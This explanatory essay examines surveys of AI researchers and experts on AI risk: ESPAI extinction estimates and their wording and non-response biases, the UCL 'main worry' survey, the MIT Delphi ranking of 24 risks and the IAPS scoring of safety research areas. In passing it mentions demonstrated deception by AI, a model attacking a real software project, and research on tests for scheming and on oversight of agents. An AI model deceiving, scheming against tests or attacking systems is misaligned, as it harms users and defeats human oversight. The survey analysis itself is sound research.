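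Everyone in the 2023 survey judged the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Nearly everyone then answered one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

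| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has extremely bad effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

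Some of these differences make sense, since a disaster within 100 years is less likely than a disaster at any time. The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet respondents gave it higher estimates on average. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the 4-point gap between 47% and 51%. Naming a specific cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable.

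Answers to the different wordings are similar enough to show that many AI researchers took the risk seriously. But a headline saying that half of them see at least a 10% chance of extinction would rely on the wording that produced the highest figure and omit the word "disempowerment". In the FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that the questions don't show how much of the risk respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind.

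Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the share who wanted more priority for safety research stayed about the same. Many people evidently have reasons for wanting safety research that don't depend on giving extinction a high probability.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would match people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116. These dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks.

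The Forecasting Research Institute found that the format of an answer can also affect people's estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with American college graduates. Those who gave the risk as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

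The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which one affected the answers. It also can't show which group was closer to the truth. A percentage scale may lead people to think in whole numbers, and examples of very rare events may make the risk in question seem very rare too.

Grace thinks the effect is probably small among AI researchers. She argues in the FAQ that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her argument addresses rounding, but many people may have no number in mind until they see the scale.

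She also argues that people who have thought about the subject at length should have come across other small probabilities, yet they don't give lower estimates. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and 5% for those who had thought little about them. This is useful evidence, but people who were already worried may have thought about the subject more.

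Grace and colleagues also report a more dramatic comparison, but two of their tables conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median is 5% for both groups. The median can't be 5% if 71% of a group answered above 10%, so at least one of the tables appears to contain an error.

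### How far non-response could change the result

The question on safety research didn't involve probabilities, so it avoids the problem of percentages, but it is still subject to *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts reached did not answer.

Without any assumption about those people, the 70% result tells us very little. Respondents were 15% of the people invited, so those who wanted more priority were 0.15 × 0.70, or about 10.5%. If no non-respondent agreed with them, the true share would be

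0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0 ≈ 10.5%

and if every non-respondent did, it would be

0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 1 ≈ 95.5%

Neither extreme is plausible. For the majority to disappear, supporters would need to be about 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else, with 21% of supporters and 9% of the others taking part. Support among all the invited researchers would then be 50%, with 46% of non-respondents wanting safety research to get more priority.

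In a January 2024 discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a stronger bias, in which researchers worried about AI were three times as likely to respond. Correcting for it would lower the share who gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance from about 40% to about 20%. Correcting for the same bias among supporters of safety research would lower the 70% to 44%.

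Several facts make a bias that large less likely. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the opening screen of the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), was similarly neutral. Most people would have had to open the survey to learn that it covered risk. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything and about 128 more stopped before the end. Even if everyone who left early opposed giving safety research more priority, support among those who opened the survey would still be about 57%.

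A bias large enough to have created the majority would therefore have to come mainly from people who never opened the survey. Some of them may have guessed what it contained, since the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds. Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no consistent effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. In the 2024 round, she asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, which is too few to show how common any reason was, but two of them listed among their reasons wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

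Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women, highly cited researchers and, to a lesser extent, people in Asia were also less likely to respond.

These gaps would matter only if the groups held very different views. Suppose that a third of non-respondents worked in industry, compared with a fifth of respondents, and that people in industry were 20 percentage points less likely to want more safety research. Correcting for this difference would lower the 70% figure by only about 2 points. But public records can't show how people felt about AI risk before they saw the invitation, which is the difference that matters most.

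The most persuasive check for selection bias uses a different question, about the risk of extinction or disempowerment. Respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part because of strong feelings about them. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for the question on safety research, though their data are public.

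The bias might also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. On balance, most of the researchers AI Impacts invited probably wanted safety research to get more priority. The 70% figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be 10 percentage points lower.

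### Objections to the questions and the funders

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. Chris Stokel-Walker reported Dietterich's reasons in the *Scientific American* article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Dietterich thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear AI threatens humanity's existence. Some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and almost any answer to them could sound alarming. He would have preferred a careful analysis of particular risks to a measure of how much people worry.

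In her FAQ, Grace responds to the general complaint that the survey focuses on existential risk. She points out that half of respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and about 95% continued to the end. She also thinks it is worth knowing whether AI researchers worry about existential risk, because people have often claimed that none of them do.

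Dietterich's point about HLMI is correct for the question on its overall effects, which tells respondents to assume that it will exist. It doesn't apply to the question on safety research or to the three extinction questions, which refer only to future AI advances or advanced AI systems. His preference for risk analysis is reasonable, but that would be a different project. His refusal shows that some people decline the survey because of their opinions, which is how non-response bias arises.

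Other critics object to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both have also funded work on existential risk from AI, so the organisers might have an incentive to produce worrying results. Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the budget went to paying respondents, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some.

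This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, and other safeguards support it. Grace and colleagues registered their plans for the 2023 survey in advance and published the questions and anonymised data. But a funder can influence research without pressuring anyone, by choosing to support people who already share its interests. That could affect which questions a survey contains, even if the organisers report every answer honestly. A funder mainly interested in discrimination or working conditions might have paid for three questions on those subjects and one on extinction.

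### What "more priority" leaves open

Suppose three researchers all answer "more". One wants a few extra grants for audits of hiring software. Another wants companies to move a third of their computing power from capabilities research to safety. The third wants governments to hire more policy experts. The survey counts their answers as agreement, although perhaps none of them would support what the others want.

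"Society" in the question could mean governments, companies, universities or donors, so it is unclear who should act. The question also includes no trade-off, and people readily agree that a worthwhile activity should have more support when they don't have to say what should have less. The difference between "more" and "much more" isn't fixed either, because a respondent might describe doubling a small budget as either one.

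Other answers from 2023 show that the 70% implies little wider agreement. Asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. So a large share of researchers must want more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research.

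The survey asked respondents to compare only one safety problem, Russell's, with other work in AI. Of those respondents, 31% said it was more valuable to work on than other problems, and 30% said it was less valuable. To learn which research people want and what they would give up for it, a survey could ask them to divide a fixed budget among, say, interpretability, defences against misuse, policy research and making models more capable.

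## Asking researchers what worries them

Respondents can choose which danger to name when a survey asks an open question instead of asking for the probability of extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk. Many more named malicious use, misinformation or the loss of jobs.

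O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by the extreme promises and threats of a few powerful voices. They are probably right that extinction isn't most AI researchers' first worry. But they also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, which is harder to establish from one open question.

### Who took part

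The UCL team collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Authors got two reminders but no payment.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
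| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 2023 ESPAI, which paid its respondents, had about twice that rate by a similarly generous count.

The UCL sample is also broader than the ESPAI's, because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%). The survey was only in English, and it probably under-represents China, which produces far more than 8% of the world's AI research.

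O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answered may differ from those who didn't. This would be a serious problem for a result near 50%, but it matters less for one near 3%. Suppose researchers whose main worry was existential risk were only a third as likely to answer as everyone else. Correcting for that would raise their share from 3.4% to about 10%, still a small minority.

### What researchers named

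The team first tried software that sorts text into topics, but the results were unhelpful, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to up to three.

| Share of answers | Worry |
|---|---|
| 10.6% | Malicious use |
| 9.9% | Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) |
| 8.8% | Misinformation |
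| 7.1% | Effects on jobs |
| 5.4% | Public misunderstanding of AI |
| 5.2% | General effects on society |
| 5.1% | Hype |
| 4.5% | Bias |
| 4.0% each | Privacy; inaccurate or unreliable output; poor regulation; alignment and control |
| 3.9% | Concentration of power |
| 3.8% each | Inequality; models whose reasoning nobody can explain |
| **3.4%** | **Existential risk** |
| 3.0–3.3% | Overuse; development for profit; irresponsibility; uncritical use |
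| 2.0–2.4% | Ethics; loss of skills; technology companies; advanced AI |
| 1.0–1.9% | Lack of human oversight; manipulation; unspecified worries; unspecified fears about safety; experts' own understanding; speed of development; energy and resources; the environment; security; low-quality AI content; training data; progress slowing down; loss of creativity; human disempowerment |
| Under 1% | Fraud; the state of AI research; specific applications; telling AI from people; transparency; costs; treating AI as human; AI output contaminating training data; geopolitics; lack of public participation |

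Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them, and 1.5% gave answers that didn't address the question. The shares add up to about 137% because many people mentioned more than one thing, although the question asked for one. Even so, only about 126 of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk.

Some of the most common worries were about people overestimating AI, and hype alone came up more often than existential risk. One respondent feared that the public doesn't realise current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods".

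The order depends partly on how the coders divided answers into categories. Malicious use and misuse are separate categories, but the example given for misuse is that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement and writes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. Someone worried about malicious use might have been thinking of email scams or of an engineered pandemic. The paper gives no figure for how often two coders working separately would have put an answer in the same category.

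Worries about losing control of AI are also spread over several rows. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment add up to 10.4%. The true share is between 4% and 10.4%, depending on how many answers the coders placed in more than one of these categories. At 10.4%, a combined category would almost have tied with malicious use for first place.

But combining related categories also raises the count of worries about how people use AI. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Under any grouping, more researchers worried about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping human control.

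### How opinions about AGI affect the answers

In the same survey, about 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% were neutral. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but the questionnaire included no definition.

Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since 95% of this group named something other than existential risk, and many may expect AGI to be beneficial.

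These answers complicate the "normal technology" conclusion. If half of the respondents think AGI is inevitable, they can't all regard AI as a normal technology, although some may expect AGI only in the distant future or define it modestly. Disbelief in AGI also can't fully explain the low share for existential risk, because the share was low among those who believe in AGI too.

Other differences were smaller. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). People in companies named hype and jobs somewhat more often than people in universities did, and almost no one in companies named the environment. According to Karanam, about the same share of each group named existential risk.

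### What a single top worry can't measure

A person's main worry isn't necessarily the danger they consider most serious, and it gives little information about the dangers that came second or third. Suppose a respondent has the following opinions about the next twenty years, with harm measured on a scale of their own:

| Danger | Chance | Harm if it happens | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread misinformation | 95% | 20 | 19 |
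| Catastrophe | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Large job losses | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |

A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks it would be five times as bad as misinformation still has good reason to name misinformation when asked what worries them.

The result depends on the harm scores. Most people would say human extinction is far more than five times as bad as misinformation. If the harm from catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, its total would be 100, and anyone who worried strictly in proportion to expected harm would name it first. But few people worry that way. They may name a problem because they see it every day, expect it soon or think their own work might help solve it.

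Suppose 40 of 100 researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but only 3 name it as their main worry. A newspaper could accurately report either that 40% of researchers see a substantial risk of catastrophe or that only 3% worry about it most. Real surveys show a similar gap. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 38–51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave outcomes such as extinction at least a 10% chance. The two surveys reached different groups of researchers, but their results don't contradict each other.

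The UCL survey suggests that researchers may be concerned about an issue even if few mention it in response to an open question. Only 1.1% of answers to the open question were about training data, but when asked directly, more than 65% of respondents wanted some limit on the use of public text and images for training, such as permission from the creator or a way to opt out. Only 3.8% named inequality, but a large majority agreed that they worried AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

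Survey researchers have known about this effect for decades. In a 1987 paper in *Science*, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott described an experiment in which they asked people to name the most important problem facing the United States. When the question was open, about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legal abortion or pollution. When they listed those four problems but let people name a different one, 60% chose from the list. A list can make minor subjects seem important, but without one, people may not think of subjects that matter to them.

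Recent news can also affect what comes to mind. The UCL survey opened less than two weeks after the European Parliament elections, and Britain held a general election while the survey was running. About 29% of respondents lived in the European Union and 11% worked in Britain. The elections may have made misinformation a more common answer, and one example in the paper is about fake videos that influence how people vote.

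O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is a fair criticism of its extinction questions, but ESPAI respondents also rated scenarios by concern, and they found false information much more concerning than a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals. On roughly comparable questions, respondents to the two surveys ranked these dangers in the same order.

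### Comparing researchers with the public

The UCL team took some of its questions from 2023 surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), so it could compare the answers.

| Opinion | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

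Researchers and the public agreed more about harms. When they chose from a list of possible negative effects, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. Researchers put reduced social contact fourth, while the public put worse customer service fourth.

The method encouraged this convergence, which O'Donovan and colleagues call surprising. Both groups chose from a list written for a survey of the general public, so neither could pick a danger missing from it. The ONS figures also have no counterpart to the open question, so they can't show whether the public would name existential risk more or less often than researchers did.

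The researchers came from all over the world and the public sample only from Britain, though the UCL team found no substantial differences when it looked at British researchers separately. The two groups may also have understood the words differently. A researcher who ticks "use of data without consent" may be thinking of training sets, while a member of the public may be thinking of unwanted advertising.

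The 87% is also compatible with researchers thinking the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), which measured opinions about risks and benefits separately. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A scientist who sees both could truthfully say that the benefits balance the risks and still want a great deal of work on safety.

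### Two earlier surveys

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found that 68% wanted AI safety research to have more priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences and found that 49% wanted this in 2016 and nearly 70% in 2022. If the surveys are comparable, most of the rise had happened by 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so alarm about chatbots can't explain it.

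The 2022 *NLP Community Metasurvey*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. IFLScience reports that 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. About 73% thought automation could plausibly change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field.

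Because "plausible" is vague, somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could agree with the statement, and so could somebody who puts it at 30%. Respondents didn't have to give a number they may not have had, but the 36% can't be converted into a probability. It also can't be compared directly with UCL's 3%, since a researcher can find a catastrophe plausible and worry more about something else.

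The survey also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, and some guesses were very inaccurate. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Researchers probably misjudge their colleagues' views because they hear more from some colleagues than from others. This supports the UCL team's reason for running the survey. In an earlier report on the results, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the team wrote that researchers' varied views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

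### Opinions about slowing down

Asking researchers what they want done is another way to find out how worried they are. In the UCL survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Disagreeing is a mild position, however, because a person could do so and still be content with the current pace.

Sandle reported a November 2026 survey in which a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Its results are harder to interpret because the survey's design is unknown.

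Slowing AI development and stopping it are different policies, and a combined figure can hide which one people prefer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

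Researchers' worries may also have changed since the UCL survey closed in July 2024. Two years later, in *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies warned that AI capabilities could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Repeating the UCL question would show whether more researchers now name that danger first. Adding a question about the probability of catastrophe would show how many think a catastrophe is likely but worry more about something else.

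## Ranking the risks and ranking the research

The Singapore Consensus lists priorities without ranking them, but four recent surveys asked people to compare problems directly. The surveys measured different things: how much harm a danger might cause, how much good further research could do, where a group of safety leaders wanted more effort, and how likely particular disasters are. A problem can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, a grave danger may be very hard to reduce or may already have plenty of people working on it.

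### A panel of 272 experts and 24 risks

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, without names, and can revise their own. A good argument can therefore persuade people whether or not its author is famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare dangers from AI. The lead researchers work at MIT and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study.

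Panel members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk or governance. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on another expert's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The final panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. About 79% were from Europe or North America, 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes also took part, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried about it than AI researchers in general.

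The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The risks came from an MIT list that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems |
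| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures of AI systems | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

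Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which keeps out uninformed guesses. But specialists may be unusually worried about the danger they study, and different groups of people scored different risks. The number of qualified raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown in the table.

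| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
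| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, says experts had to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A wave of fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial of the questionnaire, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. The change left losses between those two amounts without a level.

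Harms at the same level aren't necessarily equally bad. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equally bad only if a life is worth $100,000, but American regulators have typically used a value of around $10 million. Saeri and colleagues accept that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

These details are easy to miss in news reports. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The article gave the full definition further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would think the experts had forecast mass deaths. Nobody knows how much of the one in five refers to deaths, because the experts gave one combined probability for all ten kinds of harm.

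### Which risks came top

Experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, plus misalignment for comparison.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Qualified raters |
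|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or lower | About 17% | 9% | 125 |

The order within the top five means little because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. They measure how much the averages might change with a different set of similar experts, but not how wrong the experts might be.

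The panel gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but misalignment still missed the top five. This is possible because the ranking used average severity. Suppose experts give two risks these invented probabilities:

| Level (score) | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 17% | 13% |
| Severe (4) | 25% | 35% |
| Substantial (3) | 35% | 37% |
| Minor (2) | 15% | 13% |
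| Negligible (1) | 8% | 2% |
| **Average severity** | **3.28** | **3.44** |

Risk B ranks higher on average severity because it is less likely to turn out mild, even though risk A is more likely to be catastrophic. In the average, the step from severe to catastrophic counts for no more than the step from negligible to minor, although the first could mean millions more deaths and the second a few more injuries. A funder who cares mainly about the worst outcomes should therefore rank risks by their chance of catastrophe, which would put misalignment level with competitive dynamics and above false information.

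The researchers also let all 272 experts pick up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity, perhaps because people see it every day.

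The sharpest disagreements over severity were about how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues say AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the most divisive risks because there are no similar past events to learn from. On misalignment, one expert doubted that current AI could form goals of its own. Others pointed out that researchers had already demonstrated deception by AI. One expected that by 2030 models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40–80 hours, which might allow sustained cyberattacks. The panel finished its work eight months before Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, so its estimates don't reflect that incident.

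Experts disagreed about AI welfare partly because of how the questionnaire was designed. None of its ten kinds of harm covered harm to AI systems themselves, and experts interpreted the question differently. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against taking its low score to mean that experts consider it unimportant.

### Why the probabilities don't add up

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Adding 18 chances of 10% gives 180%, which is impossible. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

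1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But if one chain of events would cause all of them or none, the chance would be only 10%. The experts did not say which case is closer to the truth. A single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure, and a race between companies could make all three more likely. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that nobody should combine the figures.

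It is also unclear how much of each risk is due to AI. A reader commenting on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post about the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every cause, not just AI. Inequality and false information, for example, would exist without AI. If experts attribute harm to AI wherever people use it, the figures will rise as AI spreads, even if AI makes nothing worse.

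### What the study leaves out

The difference between the two scenarios may not show which risks are easiest to reduce. In the experts' estimates, mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half and from power centralisation by about two-fifths. But Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have expected work on some risks to be under way already, and that larger risks have more room to fall. They also kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few company policies.

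The researchers did not ask which measures would work, what those would cost or how much further research would help, so the study provides no evidence on tractability. A danger could rank first because it is both severe and impossible to reduce, in which case money might do more good elsewhere.

The experts said the main responsibility for addressing most risks lies with developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Airline passengers likewise depend on engineers to protect them from danger, but aviation has far stronger rules and enforcement.

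### Scoring 105 areas of research

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked specialists about tractability. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 people, mainly the authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

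- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score between 1 and 25. Multiplication penalises areas that do badly on either measure. An area with two scores of 4 gets 16, while one with a 5 and a 3 gets 15, although both pairs add up to 8.

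The table shows the five highest and three lowest areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, deception, scheming and awareness of testing | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
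| 4 | Automated oversight of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | How training algorithms affect what a model learns | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training searches for good parameters | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked high, and the theory of deep learning ranked low. Some well-known approaches came in the middle or lower. Debate was 32nd, defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections 51st, and the analysis of features and circuits inside models, which includes work with sparse autoencoders, 60th. Respondents disagreed strongly about that last area, and most of all about building AI systems whose safety can be proved, which came 45th.

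Several kinds of security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. Access control, for example, got 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The low tractability scores mean that respondents doubted $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund this work on a larger scale.

Research with a high promise score may also have harmful side effects. One respondent feared that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers create those abilities. The survey covered reducing harm and making progress, but not such side effects.

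### How certain the scores are

O'Brien and colleagues received 546 assessments, or about five per area. Oversight of agents has nine ratings on each measure, more than any other area in the top five. The variance, which measures how spread out the ratings are, is 0.50 for importance and 0.44 for tractability. The score and its margin of error follow from these figures:

- Promise score: 4.67 × 4.22 ≈ 19.7
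- Standard error of importance: √(0.50 / 9) ≈ 0.24
- Standard error of tractability: √(0.44 / 9) ≈ 0.22
- Standard error of the score: √[(4.22 × 0.24)² + (4.67 × 0.22)²] ≈ 1.44

With nine ratings, a 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors, or 3.3 points, so the score for oversight of agents could plausibly be anywhere from 16.4 to 23.0. The 18 highest-ranked areas all have scores in that range, so oversight of agents could rank anywhere from first to 18th. The calculation assumes that the nine specialists are a random sample and that their importance and tractability ratings are unrelated. If specialists who consider an area important also tend to think it tractable, the margin is wider.

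This was also one of the five areas on which respondents agreed most. The same method fails for the top-ranked area because all three people who rated its importance gave it 5, so the variance is zero and the calculation treats its importance as certain. If one of them had given it 4, the area would have ranked third, and a 3 would have put it sixth.

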